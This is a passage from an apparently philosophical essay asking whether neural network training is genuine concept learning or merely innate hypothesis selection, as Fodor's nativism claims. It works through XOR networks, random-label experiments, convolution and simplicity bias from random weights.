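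This part of the argument is open to doubt. Shea's reasoning concerns how the network came to respond to those letters. After training, the network receives only coded text, and if it stopped responding to the letters it would stop responding to vowels too, so the dependence then seems to run the other way. Shea argues similarly about newborn babies, saying that their ability to detect faces seems to depend on their ability to detect arrangements of blobs. He admits that it isn't clear, in that case, how to assess the "what if" claims the theory relies on.

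The other theory, infotel semantics, is Shea's own and suits NETtalk better. A state may correlate with countless things. On this theory, its content is given by the correlation that explains why training or evolution made the system behave as it does. NETtalk's output units represent phonemes because the modellers used phonemes as the standard of correctness. Before training, the hidden layer has correlations but no content. After training, the processing that follows the hidden layer uses the difference between the clusters to get the phonemes right, which works because the clusters correlate with vowels and consonants. Infotel semantics includes the history of training from the start, so it doesn't face the same difficulty.

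A critic could still object that any content in NETtalk derives from the people who wrote the targets. That may be a reason to deny that the network has concepts of its own, but it doesn't suggest that the hidden layer represented vowels before training.

NETtalk's input represented text from the start, but Shea argues that it played only a causal role in training, so its content does not explain how the clusters formed. The coded text caused activity that correlated with features of the words, and the learning algorithm used those correlations to form the clusters. The network did not define a vowel as some complicated property of letter strings.

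### Why Shea calls it learning

A surgeon might also be able to give a brain a new representation without any inference, so Shea needs a further reason for calling the process learning. He finds it in a theory of face recognition by the psychologists John Morton and Mark Johnson. Half an hour after birth, babies prefer to look at moving patterns arranged roughly like a face. Shea accepts that this bias is innate. The bias gives a second system many views of faces, and that system picks up which properties distinguish one face from another and which stay the same across views of one person. Eventually the baby can recognize a particular man, John.

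In Morton and Johnson's theory, a baby comes to represent John because the second system picks up statistical properties of the images that come from him. If seeing John merely triggered the representation, it would be an accident that the trigger had to be John. The baby could not have inherited this information, because its inherited capacities evolved before John existed. Shea counts the process as learning because it extracts the information in the new representation from the environment. NETtalk meets the same condition, since the information about English spelling in its clusters came from the training words.

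This also deals with the d/D problem, Fodor's puzzle about why people acquire the concept DOORKNOB from doorknobs and never from giraffes. As Margolis and Laurence put it, learning mechanisms extract information, and giraffes provide no information about doorknobs.

Margolis and Laurence had already argued that people can learn without testing hypotheses. People learn a telephone number by repeating it, without guessing the number and looking for confirmation. Someone who sees a black swan for the first time forms the concept BLACK SWAN on the spot. Margolis and Laurence also describe a mechanism that monitors how often two properties, F and G, occur together. If many things have both and few have only one, it forms the concept F AND G. This is fairly close to what a network does, although the mechanism builds a complex concept from properties it can already detect.

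Margolis and Laurence use ZEBRA as their example of a primitive concept. A child who meets zebras records their shape, markings and way of moving, and associates these with a new mental symbol. The child also assumes that zebras share some hidden nature, and so will stop calling something a zebra after learning that it is a painted horse. Together these dispositions make up what Margolis and Laurence call a sustaining mechanism, which keeps the symbol connected to zebras. The child needs a good deal of innate equipment for this, but the equipment is general and would have produced GIRAFFE if the child had met giraffes instead.

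Margolis and Laurence think Fodor moved too quickly from one requirement to another. He began with the modest idea that concept learning is in some sense rational. He took this to mean that experience must provide evidence, and then that the learner must work out how the evidence bears on an explicit hypothesis. They reject that last requirement. They think the learner's mechanisms need only reliably produce concepts that reflect the environment, even if the learner never assesses any evidence.

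At the 2005 symposium Fodor had asked for an alternative definition of learning. Margolis and Laurence admit that they don't have one, but find it ironic that Fodor, who argued for decades that hardly any word can be defined, should hold this against them. Instead they list three features of typical learning:

- Causal contact with the environment changes the learner.
- The system that changes has the function of changing in this way.
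- The content of the experience is related to the content of what is learned.

Training clearly has the first feature. It also has the second, although the learning algorithm got its function from engineers, whereas a child's perceptual system got its function from evolution. A lucky blow to the head lacks the second feature because a skull has no such function.

The third feature is harder to apply. NETtalk's clusters are related to the words it received, but Margolis and Laurence also say that the processes behind learning depend on the contents of the mental states involved. Gradient descent works the same way whatever its numbers stand for. NETtalk therefore learned if learning requires only a match between experience and result, but not if the process must depend on contents, in which case only Shea's account is loose enough to include it. Weiskopf (2008), in *The Origins of Concepts*,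 requires psychological processes that are sensitive to a range of epistemic factors, which leaves much the same question open.

### Fodor's attractors and other nativist replies

Fodor answered Margolis and Laurence in *LOT 2* (2008). He granted that learning a theory can cause someone to acquire a concept, but denied that this counts as learning the concept. He said the ancient Greeks thought stars were holes in the heavens. This false theory let them think about stars, but it was hardly evidence about what STAR applies to. Margolis and Laurence reply that Fodor had set out to show that concept learning is impossible, which a few odd cases can't establish.

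In Fodor's alternative account, people first learn a stereotype, a statistical summary of what things of some kind are usually like. An automatic process in the brain then turns the stereotype into a concept. In a review of *LOT 2*, Mark Wilson quotes Fodor's description of this process, in which psychology produces the stereotype and "then neurology takes over". Wilson calls this "obscure mysticism" and complains that Fodor gave up on learning after dismissing only very simple models of it.

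Fodor suggested that the process might work through attractors, an idea from the study of networks. An attractor is a state that a system moves into from any nearby state, as a ball released on the side of a hollow rolls to the bottom. In Fodor's picture, the brain has a landscape of such hollows, each corresponding to a concept. Experience with dogs gives a person a stereotype close to the hollow for DOG, and the brain then settles into that concept without further learning. Rule and Piantadosi report that he took the initial shape of this landscape to be innate but left open whether experience might later reshape it.

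We could describe training in similar terms, since gradient descent also moves downhill into a hollow, but its landscape is not innate. The height at each point is the loss, which depends on the training data as well as the architecture, so changing the targets moves the hollows. Some networks also have attractors in their activity, and Shea includes these among the representations that training can create. Fodor's proposal therefore applies to networks only in the version where experience reshapes the landscape, and biology explains less as experience reshapes it more.

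The proposal also conflicts with Fodor's argument against learning, as Margolis and Laurence point out. If people learn stereotypes by testing hypotheses, they would already need the stereotype to state the right hypothesis, which is the circularity Fodor describes. If they learn stereotypes in some other way, then not all learning is hypothesis testing, and perhaps people learn concepts in that other way too. The second option is a particular problem for a nativist who wants to dismiss training as brute causation, because networks are good at forming statistical summaries of experience.

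Margolis and Laurence add that the same stereotype can lead to different concepts. Many people have practically the same stereotype for gerbils and hamsters, yet have separate concepts of them. Cultures largely agree on the best examples of the basic colours but draw the boundaries in different places, which is hard to explain if everyone's brain turns the same stereotype into the same concept. They devote a chapter of *The Building Blocks of Thought* (Laurence and Margolis, 2024) to the topic, setting Fodor's account against the importance of cultural learning.

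Georges Rey takes a different approach in *Innate and Learned* (2014), which responds to the Harvard psychologist Susan Carey's argument that children gain expressive power when they learn about number. Rey doubts that evidence about when children manifest a concept can show anything about expressive power, and he thinks the analogies Carey describes presuppose the power they are supposed to explain. He could say much the same about NETtalk, since the clusters show when the network began to sort vowels but not what it was capable of expressing. Carey (2014) replied that new primitives can be learned, and that the learning mechanisms are the key to understanding what it is to possess a concept. But Rey's objection is about what training adds, so it doesn't show that training is a brute causal process.

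The philosopher M. J. Cain raises a more modest doubt in *Learning, Concept Acquisition and Psychological Essentialism* (2013). He accepts that people could in principle learn primitive concepts, but doubts that children's experience is rich enough for the process that Margolis and Laurence describe. Water is water because of its microscopic structure, but Cain argues that milk is milk because of where it comes from and what it is for. A synthetic liquid with the chemistry of cow's milk, made by reptiles on a planet without mammals, would not be milk. Yet children hear similar things about water and milk, including that animals need them and where people get them. Nothing in their experience shows that origin and function are essential to milk but not to water, so two children might well end up with different concepts.

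NETtalk had more help than these children, because every training word came with the right pronunciation. A version of Cain's problem remains, though, because those pronunciations didn't determine whether the clusters were about vowels or about the spellings that usually produce them. Deciding between the two required the two theories of content. Cain's argument is a good reason to be cautious about which concept a learner has acquired, but a much weaker reason to say that no learning took place.

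### Whether this changes the meaning of "learning"

Fodor could insist that learning means a rational transition between contents. By that definition NETtalk learned nothing, and Shea would agree that its clusters did not come from such a transition. Shea calls this the grain of truth in Fodor's nativism, because he thinks very many of the representations behind intelligent behaviour did not come from one either.

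But the definition would make Fodor's conclusion much less interesting. "Nobody learns any concept" would mean only that nobody infers a new concept from the contents of old ones. It would not follow that psychology cannot help explain where concepts come from. The conclusion sounded outrageous because it seemed to treat acquiring the concept of a cow by meeting cows as no different from acquiring it by swallowing a pill.

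Fodor introduced his requirement by contrasting meeting cows with a blow to the head, and training belongs with meeting cows. Shea keeps this contrast but gives up Fodor's theory of what explains it. This changes the theory of learning, but not simply by giving the word "learning" a different meaning. Shea seems to have the better argument on whether training is like a blow to the head.

His criterion is still too generous. A footprint in wet cement embodies information about a boot, and a photograph embodies information about a face, but cement and film don't learn. We need a way to tell when a process has extracted information in the sense that learning requires.

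### Changing the data

One way to tell whether training is learning or mere causal change is to change only the data and see whether the outcome changes to match. A pill that gives someone the concept COW would do so whatever cows were like. A trigger determines whether a concept becomes available, but not what the concept is about.

The one-unit classifier described earlier passes this test. One example with a target of 1 raised its output from 0.5 to 0.73. With a target of 0, the same example would have lowered the weight and bias to −0.5 instead of raising them to 0.5, and the output would have fallen to 0.27. The direction of the change therefore depends on the label, whereas the effect of a blow to the head does not.

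The footprint in cement also passes this test, since a different boot leaves a different print. The test must therefore also require that the result guide the system's responses to new cases. NETtalk meets this condition because it can use its clusters to pronounce words outside its training set, but the footprint does not guide any response by the cement to the next boot.

But passing doesn't show exactly what has been learned. Carey uses the example of the indigo bunting, a bird that navigates by the stars. Rule and Piantadosi explain that buntings raised without a view of the night sky never develop this ability, and that a planetarium with a false star map can leave them permanently disoriented. So what a bird acquires depends on the sky it saw. But Rule and Piantadosi suggest that the bird may have had the concept NORTH STAR all along and only needed to find out where the star was.

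The test also helps with copied networks. If an engineer copies NETtalk's weights onto a new machine, the copy's clusters still depend on the words that trained the original, since different words would have given both machines different clusters. But copying extracts nothing from English, so the learning took place in the original and the copy received the results.

### Training on random labels

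In an influential experiment reported in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang and colleagues (2017) took CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one. One picture of a dog might now be labeled "ship" and another "frog". They kept the training procedure the same, including the step sizes.

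The networks still learned to give every training picture its assigned label. They were wrong on about 90% of new pictures, the same error rate as random guessing among ten classes. Zhang and colleagues also varied the probability that each label was replaced. As that probability approached 1, the error on new pictures approached 90%.

So the outcome varied appropriately with the data. The networks could carry information over to new pictures only when the labels contained information about what was in the pictures. The result also counts against the idea that labels merely trigger categories already present in the network, because nobody could plausibly have built in a category for an arbitrary assortment of dogs, ships and frogs.

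A network trained on random labels memorizes which label goes with which picture. This resembles learning a telephone number by rote, which Margolis and Laurence count as learning. But the network does not learn a concept of dogs or of anything else the labels might have picked out. Good performance on the training examples is therefore weak evidence of concept learning, and good performance on new examples is much better evidence.

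Later work showed that even these networks pick up something general. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) trained networks on randomly labelled pictures, then on different pictures with either real or random labels. The first stage often helped the second. Although the labels were meaningless, the pictures were real photographs, and the networks' weights came to align with the main ways in which the photographs varied. Under some conditions the first stage did harm instead, because the later layers had become too specialized. The networks had extracted information about what photographs are like, but none about which things belong to the same category.

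The results left open why neural networks succeed on new examples, and researchers are still discussing this. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that classical learning theory attributed such success to the learner being limited to simple patterns, but a learner that can fit random labels has no such limit. Regularization, which restrains a network with penalties and similar devices, does not explain the success either, since Zhang and colleagues found it neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance on new examples.

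Correctly labelled training data can't fully explain why a trained network also works on new pictures. Suppose someone trains a large network on correctly labelled pictures, together with some extra pictures that have random labels. If the network can fit them all, it ends up with weights that are perfect on the correctly labelled pictures but no better than chance on the extra ones. Those weights fit the correct labels just as well as the weights found by ordinary training, which uses only the correctly labelled pictures. The correct labels therefore don't determine which of these weights training finds, and part of the explanation must lie in the network and the way it is trained.

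## Whether the space of possible weight settings is an innate hypothesis space

The random-label experiments suggest that a network's design explains part of its success, but a nativist can argue that the design matters far more than that. Choosing an architecture, meaning the units and the connections between them, fixes the set of functions the network can compute. Training only changes the weights, so no amount of data can produce a function outside that set. The nativist can conclude that training selects from functions that were available before the first example, and that a network with a new dog feature is therefore no counterexample to Fodor.

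Rule and Piantadosi give this argument when they set out Fodor's case, pointing out that changing a network's weights does not change what it can learn by adjusting them. Similarly, evidence can change the probability a Bayesian learner assigns to each hypothesis, but it can't add a hypothesis that the prior left out. The argument applies even if gradient descent states no hypotheses, because it concerns the range of possible results, not the process that picks one.

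### Fixed rules and changing rules

Alan Turing (1950) raised the same puzzle 25 years before Fodor's book. He asked how a machine can learn by changing its rules if those rules should describe completely how it will react, whatever its history and whatever changes it undergoes. He answered that the basic rules never change, and that the rules changed by learning are "of a rather less pretentious kind, claiming only an ephemeral validity". He compared this to the United States Constitution but didn't explain the parallel. Presumably he meant that ordinary laws come and go under a Constitution that stays much the same. In a network, the architecture and the update rule would correspond to the Constitution, and the weights to the ordinary laws.

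Rule and Piantadosi side with Turing. A nativist could accept Turing's answer and add that the Constitution permitted every law Congress later passed. But permitting a law is different from passing it, and most of the dispute is about whether that difference matters.

At the 2005 symposium *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition*, Alison Gopnik described an argument with her collaborator, the philosopher of science Clark Glymour. When she complained about nativists, he replied that anyone who thinks a learner cannot reach every logically possible conclusion is a nativist too, and that the remaining disagreement was only about degree. Gopnik agreed that in some sense a constraint dictates all of a learner's conclusions in advance, but she thought this was much weaker than what Fodor meant by "innate".

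### A network small enough to list

A single threshold unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, is a network small enough for us to list every function and see what the argument establishes. It works like the logistic classifier described earlier, except that it outputs 1 if its weighted total, including the bias, is above 0, and 0 otherwise. There are four possible pairs of inputs, and a function must assign 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 functions, which logicians call Boolean functions.

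Suppose the random starting weights are 0.3 and −0.8, with a bias of 0.1. The unit then outputs 1 exactly when the second input is 0, so it computes "not the second input". With both weights at 1 and a bias of −0.5, it would compute OR.

| First input | Second input | Random start | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

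A single unit can compute 14 of the 16 functions. The exceptions are XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and its negation, which is 1 when the inputs match. For XOR, with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b, the proof is short:

1. Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so b is 0 or less.
2. Either input alone must give 1, so w₁ + b and w₂ + b are both above 0.
3. Adding these two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b is greater than −b, which is 0 or more.
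4. But inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, which requires w₁ + w₂ + b to be 0 or less. This contradicts step 3.

Training can't overcome this limit. If an engineer trains the logistic version on the four rows of the XOR truth table, the loss is lowest when both weights and the bias are 0, and the unit then outputs 0.5 for every input.

Adding two hidden units between the inputs and the output removes the limit. One hidden unit can compute OR and the other AND. The output unit gives OR a weight of 1 and AND a weight of −1, with a bias of −0.5, so its total is above 0 only when OR is true and AND is false, which is XOR. Reversing the three signs gives the negation of XOR. For any of the other 14 functions, one hidden unit can compute the function and the output unit can copy it.

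Adding units has therefore let the network compute things that no change of weights could. Quartz and Sejnowski (1997), in *The neural basis of cognitive development*, proposed that the growing brain gains representational power in a similar way. *On the impossibility of acquiring more powerful structures* (1986) used a simple neural network to argue that more powerful structures can emerge through self-organization, without combining old concepts in the way Fodor had in mind. A nativist will answer that the rules of growth existed from the start and determine every network that growth could produce. But the same answer applies to any system that follows rules, so we learn very little about a particular system from it.

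### Realizing, computing and representing

Suppose that the network with two hidden units also starts out computing "not the second input". To say that it already has XOR could mean any of three things:

- **The architecture could realize XOR.** Some setting of the weights would compute it. This is true.
- **The present network computes XOR.** This is false, because the network gives the wrong output for two of the four pairs of inputs.
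- **The present network represents a property that XOR could track**, such as exactly one of two lamps being on. Nothing in the network gives us a reason to believe this.

Fodor's charge of circularity is about what a learner must already represent. The subject in his card-sorting experiment needed the concept GREEN because she had to think of the cards as green. The space of possible weight settings only determines what the network could compute with different weights, and nothing inside the untrained network represents those other settings.

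Even a network that computes XOR may not represent anything in particular. If its inputs encode whether each of two lamps is on, its output indicates whether exactly one is on. If the same inputs encode how two people voted, its output indicates whether the two disagreed. The weight space is the same in both cases, so the property of disagreeing can't be one of the items in it.

The list also doesn't show what the network could learn. If every weight and bias in the logistic version of the larger network starts at 0, and the engineer trains it on all four rows of XOR at once, the gradient is exactly 0. Training therefore never changes the weights or biases, even though some setting in the network's weight space computes XOR.

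### Whether possibility is enough

A nativist can grant all this and reply that the dispute was only about what is possible. Fodor concluded in 1975 that learning cannot increase expressive power. On this view, if some setting of the weights computes XOR, then XOR was within the network's expressive power before training, whatever the network was computing at the time.

Georges Rey defends a position of this kind about people in *Innate and Learned*, which distinguishes two kinds of expressive power. Semantic expressive power, the kind that concerned Fodor, covers everything a mind's primitive concepts and logic could in principle express. Functioning psychological expressive power covers what a person can actually use in thinking at a given time. Rey calls the concepts a person can use "manifest", and allows that someone may possess a concept that isn't manifest yet. Learning can increase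 functioning expressive power without changing semantic expressive power. Rey therefore concludes that concepts are innate and, in many cases, also learned. On this view, training a network on XOR would only make XOR manifest.

In *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, Carey calls this notion of possession "unproblematic, but empty". If possessing a concept means being able to end up with it, then even extreme anti-nativists must agree that babies possess QUARK and DEMOCRACY, because some of them will one day use these concepts. Carey thinks that questions about expressive power make sense only for manifest concepts, since only these are available for further learning.

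Carey doesn't dismiss proofs about what a system could express. For example, the logic of "and", "or" and "not" provably cannot express arithmetic, while a richer logic can if it includes a principle about one-to-one correspondence. But such a proof bears on children only if they start out with the richer logic in a usable form. Carey admits that she would withdraw her claim that learning the whole numbers increases expressive power if children do start out with it.

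By this standard, an untrained network's weight space is a poor match for semantic expressive power, which depends on primitives that already mean something. A speaker can express a sentence that nobody has ever uttered because its words already have meanings and the rules for combining them already operate. Random weights include no meaningful parts that could be combined into a dog feature, and training changes the parts themselves. Changing a network's weights is more like rewriting the Python interpreter than writing a new Python program. A nativist could treat the training program and the network as one system whose rules never change, but those rules are Turing's basic rules, which contain arithmetic but no concepts.

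Carey uses the indigo bunting again to explain why "hypothesis space" is a misleading name for a set of possible outcomes. A nestling finds north by detecting the point around which the night sky rotates, and then stores the pattern of stars there. Evolution could hardly have supplied the pattern, because the earth's axis slowly shifts, and Vega will one day replace Polaris as the North Star. In a planetarium where the sky rotates around some other point, the birds treat that point as north. They could therefore learn to treat any of a huge number of points this way, and a scientist could map the possibilities. But the nestling's brain contains no description of these possibilities, and the bird never chooses between them.

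Rey argues that because any finite set of observations fits infinitely many hypotheses, a learner who settles on one must be selecting it from hypotheses it can already express. Carey replies with the example of KANGADILE, a concept that applies to kangaroos until 2040 and to crocodiles after that. She says a child who meets a kangaroo forms KANGAROO without considering KANGADILE, because the mechanism that forms animal concepts doesn't produce concepts like that. Gradient descent seems to fit Carey's description better than Rey's, because it follows one path through weight space and calculates nothing about the settings it never visits, including the many that would fit the data equally well.

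At the 2005 symposium, Sourabh Niyogi of MIT suggested that nativists and developmental psychologists differ only in perspective. In his experiment, people dragged blocks together on a screen, and some blocks made others light up. They had to work out the meanings of three invented verbs, "gorp", "pilk" and "seb". Some people never discovered that there were four kinds of block, and thought all three verbs meant "cause to light up". Others discovered the kinds and could tell the verbs apart. Niyogi said that a developmental psychologist would credit the second group with new concepts, whereas a nativist would count every concept that either group could reach under any theory, and so would see no difference between them. Fodor objected that people need concepts before they can state theories. Still, only the developmental psychologist's way of counting explains why just the second group could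 tell the verbs apart.

### Every book in the alphabet

If possibility is enough to make a concept innate, then a keyboard innately possesses *The Hobbit* and every English book not yet written, because it can produce any English text. Turing compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets. By the same reasoning, a blank notebook has innate contents, namely everything that anyone could write in it. Nativism in this sense is no threat to empiricists, because it is true even of blank notebooks.

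Rule and Piantadosi use the philosopher David Chalmers's test for merely verbal disputes, which is to ban the disputed words and see what disagreement remains. Without the words "innate" and "possess", the nativist's claim about training is that a trained network is in a state that its architecture allowed, which nobody denies.

Claims about what an architecture allows can be informative, however, when they rule something out. For example, a single threshold unit can't compute XOR. But the network with two hidden units can compute all 16 functions, so we can't tell from its architecture which one it will end up computing. In general, an architecture that allows more results explains less about any particular one.

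### Universal minds with limited memory

Rule and Piantadosi agree with Fodor that learning can't increase the theoretical expressive power of a human mind, but their reason is that this power is already at its maximum. They think people are Turing-universal, meaning able to carry out any computation that any computer could. Turing designed his machine as a model of a human "computer", a mathematician working with pencil and paper. People can also learn universal systems and reason about how they behave, which Rule and Piantadosi think only a universal mind could do.

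Such systems can be very simple. Rule 110 is a row of black and white squares, and eight rules determine each square's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. With the right starting row, it can perform any computation. So if concepts are computations, a mind that can also perform any computation could express every concept. Rule and Piantadosi consider it incoherent to suppose that such a mind becomes able to think about foxes only by acquiring FOX.

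They use the same idea against Fodor's 1981 premise that word-sized concepts have no internal structure. A text file is made of bits, not smaller text files. Similarly, a concept might be built from computations that are not concepts. PAINT could then have a definition that nobody can state in English, because it uses operations we have no words for.

Rule and Piantadosi say this reasoning doesn't depend on any theory of what gives concepts their content, but it's hard to see how it could avoid depending on one. A machine that can perform every computation may not be able to think about everything. In Fodor's theory, DOG is about dogs because of a causal connection to dogs, and a universal machine could run the same computation in a world without dogs, just as one network can compute XOR for lamps or for votes.

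The claim of universality also doesn't carry over to an ordinary layered network of fixed size, which stops after a limited number of steps. The smallest such network can't even compute XOR. Rule and Piantadosi's point about limited resources is more useful here. They think Fodor made a mistake by deliberately considering minds with unlimited memory and time, because real learners have strict limits and can learn ways around them.

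One way is chunking, which means grouping several items and giving the group its own symbol. Suppose a mind can combine at most five symbols at once. It can't form a concept that needs six primitives until it groups them into two chunks of three and gives each chunk a symbol. It can then form the concept by combining those two symbols.

Something similar happens in the XOR network. The output unit is a single threshold unit, so it can compute only 14 of the 16 Boolean functions of any two inputs. If the hidden units copy the network's inputs, no setting of the output unit's own weights will produce XOR, but if they compute OR and AND, some settings will. Training the hidden units has therefore extended which functions of the network's inputs the output unit can compute, although the full weight space is the same.

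### Possession as an amount of information

Rule and Piantadosi's main proposal is to stop treating possession as a matter of yes or no. Let T(c) be the total information needed to specify a concept c, and let R(c) be the information that a learner must still extract from its environment in order to pick out c. Then:

degree of possession of c = T(c) − R(c)

The remaining information must have come from the learner, just as someone who picks four avocados and ends up with ten must have had six already. It would be odd to say that this person had ten all along only because there were always more to pick.

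They illustrate the measure with word processors that can all produce any text but have different buttons. They estimate that specifying *The Hobbit* letter by letter takes about 587,000 bits, where one bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. If a program has a button for each of the 19 chapters, the user only has to specify their order. There are 19! possible orders, so this takes log₂(19!), or about 57 bits.

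| Buttons for *The Hobbit* | Bits the user must supply | Share of the text possessed |
|---|---|---|
| None, only letter keys | 587,000 | almost 0% |
| One for each of 4,850 sentences | about 52,400 | 91% |
| One for each of 19 chapters | 57 | over 99.9% |
| One for the whole book | almost none | almost 100% |

Rule and Piantadosi give 36,316 bits and a share of 94% for the sentence buttons, but they seem to have used natural logarithms there. The table gives the figures in bits. The measure gives the answers we would expect, since all four programs have the same expressive power but only those with buttons for the book contain much of *The Hobbit*.

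The measure also works for the 16 Boolean functions. If they all count equally, specifying one takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits. A network that can compute all 16, and has no bias towards any, must get all 4 bits from its training data, one for each row of the table. Its possession of XOR is 4 − 4 = 0 bits before training and 4 bits afterwards. Turing similarly pointed out that when a pupil is taught only by rewards and punishments, the information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments.

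Picking one of the 14 functions that a single threshold unit can compute takes log₂ 14, or about 3.8 bits, compared with 4 bits for picking from all 16 Boolean functions of two inputs. The unit's architecture therefore supplies about 0.2 bits towards each of the 14. For instance, OR and XOR have the same first three rows, but a single unit that fits those rows must give 1 in the fourth because it can't compute XOR. R is infinite for XOR, since no amount of data will let the unit learn it. Rule and Piantadosi call a concept "anti-possessed" when the learner's starting point makes it harder to acquire.

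Real networks favour some functions over others, so the number of bits they need varies by function. The effort of learning varies too. *Neural Networks Track the Logical Complexity of Boolean Concepts* (Carcassi and Szymanik, 2022) compared the effort networks need to learn Boolean categories with the effort predicted by theories in which people think in a language-like code. The two were similar, though how closely they matched varied substantially with the code's logical operators.

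One objection is that a brute trigger might also supply information, so a fall in R(c) need not be learning. Rule and Piantadosi answer that in Bayesian models, the evidence that makes a hypothesis more probable also reduces the information needed to select it. Confirming a belief, which Fodor contrasted with acquiring a concept, would then be a way to acquire a concept gradually. This answer works for learners that are at least roughly Bayesian. For networks in general, changing the data is a better test of whether the information served as evidence.

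The measure also doesn't determine when a system begins to represent something. A network that has received half the bits it needs for a dog feature doesn't obviously half-represent dogs. But the measure does provide an answer to the claim that everything was there from the start, because it separates what the learner already had from what it received.

A network with a billion weights stored at 16 bits each takes up 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes. The program that defines the architecture and the training procedure is tiny by comparison, and so is the seed that generates the starting weights. An engineer can reproduce the trained network exactly from the program, the seed and the data, but without the data can reproduce only the untrained network. Computation can't create information, so any information in the trained network beyond what the program and the seed contain must have come from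 the data. This doesn't prove that any particular feature came from the data, since a simple enough feature could be implicit in a short program, and nobody knows how many bits the concept DOG takes in a network or in a person.

Scherlis and Belrose's estimate for Pythia 31M gives a rough idea of how little a random start contributes. The odds they gave against drawing the trained network at random correspond to about 1.2 billion bits, while listing its 31 million weights at 32 bits each takes slightly less than 1 billion. If the estimate is about right, the starting distribution is a somewhat worse guide to the trained network than no guide at all. The figure covers every detail of one model's behaviour, so a single feature would need far fewer bits.

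## What architecture and random initialization supply before training

A random draw of weights almost never reproduces a particular trained model, but both the draw and the architecture can favour some kinds of behaviour over others. Both are in place before training, so a nativist would naturally look there for innate concepts. They contain inductive biases, which are easy to mistake for concepts. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favour some generalizations over others that fit the same data.

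### How convolution builds in indifference to position

In a simple layered network, each hidden unit has its own weight for every pixel. Training one unit to respond to an edge in the top left corner of a picture therefore doesn't help the network detect edges in the bottom right. A convolutional layer instead applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in the picture.

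A row of eight pixels is enough to show the effect. If the filter has two arbitrarily chosen weights, 0.4 and −0.9, each output is 0.4 times one pixel minus 0.9 times the next.

| Picture | Pixels | Filter outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Bar on the left | 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 0, −0.9, −0.5, 0.4, 0, 0, 0 |
| Bar three places to the right | 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, −0.9, −0.5, 0.4 |

When the bar moves three places, the outputs move with it and their values stay the same. If the next layer keeps only the largest output, an operation called max pooling, it gets 0.4 for both pictures. The two results would match with any other weights too, so the network's response doesn't depend on the bar's position even before training.

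In practice each pooling unit covers only a small neighbourhood, so invariance to position is partial and builds up over several layers. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (Baek, Song and colleagues, 2021) attributes this kind of invariance mostly to convolution, pooling and the stacking of layers. The study used AlexNet, an influential image network from 2012. Its last convolutional layer has 43,264 units in a 13 × 13 grid with 256 filters, so 169 units share each filter.

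Convolution is a bias, not a concept. It makes what the network learns about a shape in one part of an image apply in other parts, whether the shape is a dog, a doorknob or a letter. The engineer who chose it may have believed that objects stay the same when they move, but nothing in the network represents that belief.

### Why random weights favour simple functions

The random starting weights also introduce a bias, even though nobody designed one into them. The threshold unit described earlier, with two inputs, can compute 14 functions. If an engineer draws its two weights and its bias term independently from a standard Gaussian, the probabilities of these functions follow from the geometry of the three numbers:

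| Functions | Probability of each |
|---|---|
| Always 1; always 0 | 27.7% |
| Copy or reverse one of the inputs (4 functions) | 4.8% |
| OR and its negation | 4.2% |
| "First but not second", "second but not first", and their negations | 3.5% |
| AND and its negation | 1.5% |

The two constant functions are so common because the bias term contributes to every total and often outweighs both weights. AND is rarer because it needs a negative bias term that neither weight can overcome alone but the two can overcome together.

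We can express each function's probability in bits, as in Rule and Piantadosi's measure of possession. If all 14 functions were equally likely, picking one would take 3.8 bits. With Gaussian weights, "always 1" takes only 1.9 bits and AND takes 6.1. Random initialization therefore lowers the number of bits needed for "always 1" and raises it for AND, but doesn't change which functions the unit can compute.

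In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied the same effect in a larger network, with ten layers and seven inputs that were each 0 or 1. The inputs have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They drew random weights 100 million times and recorded which function the network computed each time. They measured a function's complexity by how far its string of 128 outputs could be compressed, much like a computer file.

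Simple functions turned up far more often than complex ones. The strength of this bias depended on the standard deviation of the starting weights, which the researchers varied from 1 to 8. The bias was weaker at 8, but they estimated that the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average function. That is equivalent to about 83 of the 128 bits needed to pick out one function from all of them.

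Even a bias of that size was too weak for good learning, because complex functions outnumber simple ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. At a standard deviation of 1, the probability of each function fell roughly as 2^(−K), which cancelled this growth, so the network was about equally likely to start at any level of complexity. At a standard deviation of 8, the probability fell too slowly to cancel the growth, and most random draws gave complex functions.

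Mingard and colleagues then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 input combinations until they made no mistakes, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picked one of these at random would do no better than chance on the test. The strongly biased network did well on simple target functions, and the weakly biased one did much worse on them. Both did badly on very complex targets. This helps explain why training ends at weights that work on new examples when so many others fit the old ones, which the random-label experiments left open.

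Changing the spread of the weights might also have changed how well gradient descent works, which would confound the comparison. To partly address this, the researchers predicted the results without training any networks. They combined the probabilities from random draws with a measure of how well functions at each level of complexity fitted the data, and the prediction was close to what training produced.

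In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, Mingard, Rees and colleagues reported a similar pattern for handwritten digits and small colour photographs. They cautioned that simplicity is probably one of many biases in networks, and that their methods were unlikely to explain how learning new features improves performance. The bias also has no particular connection to dogs, since it favours functions with compressible outputs whatever the seven inputs stand for, whether animals or light switches.

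### Which kind of nativism these biases support

Ramsey and Stich (1990), in *Connectionism and Three Levels of Nativism*, explain why a nativist would prove very little by arguing that any inbuilt bias refutes the blank slate. They identify three conclusions, of increasing strength, in Noam Chomsky's argument that children hear too little evidence to learn a language without innate help.

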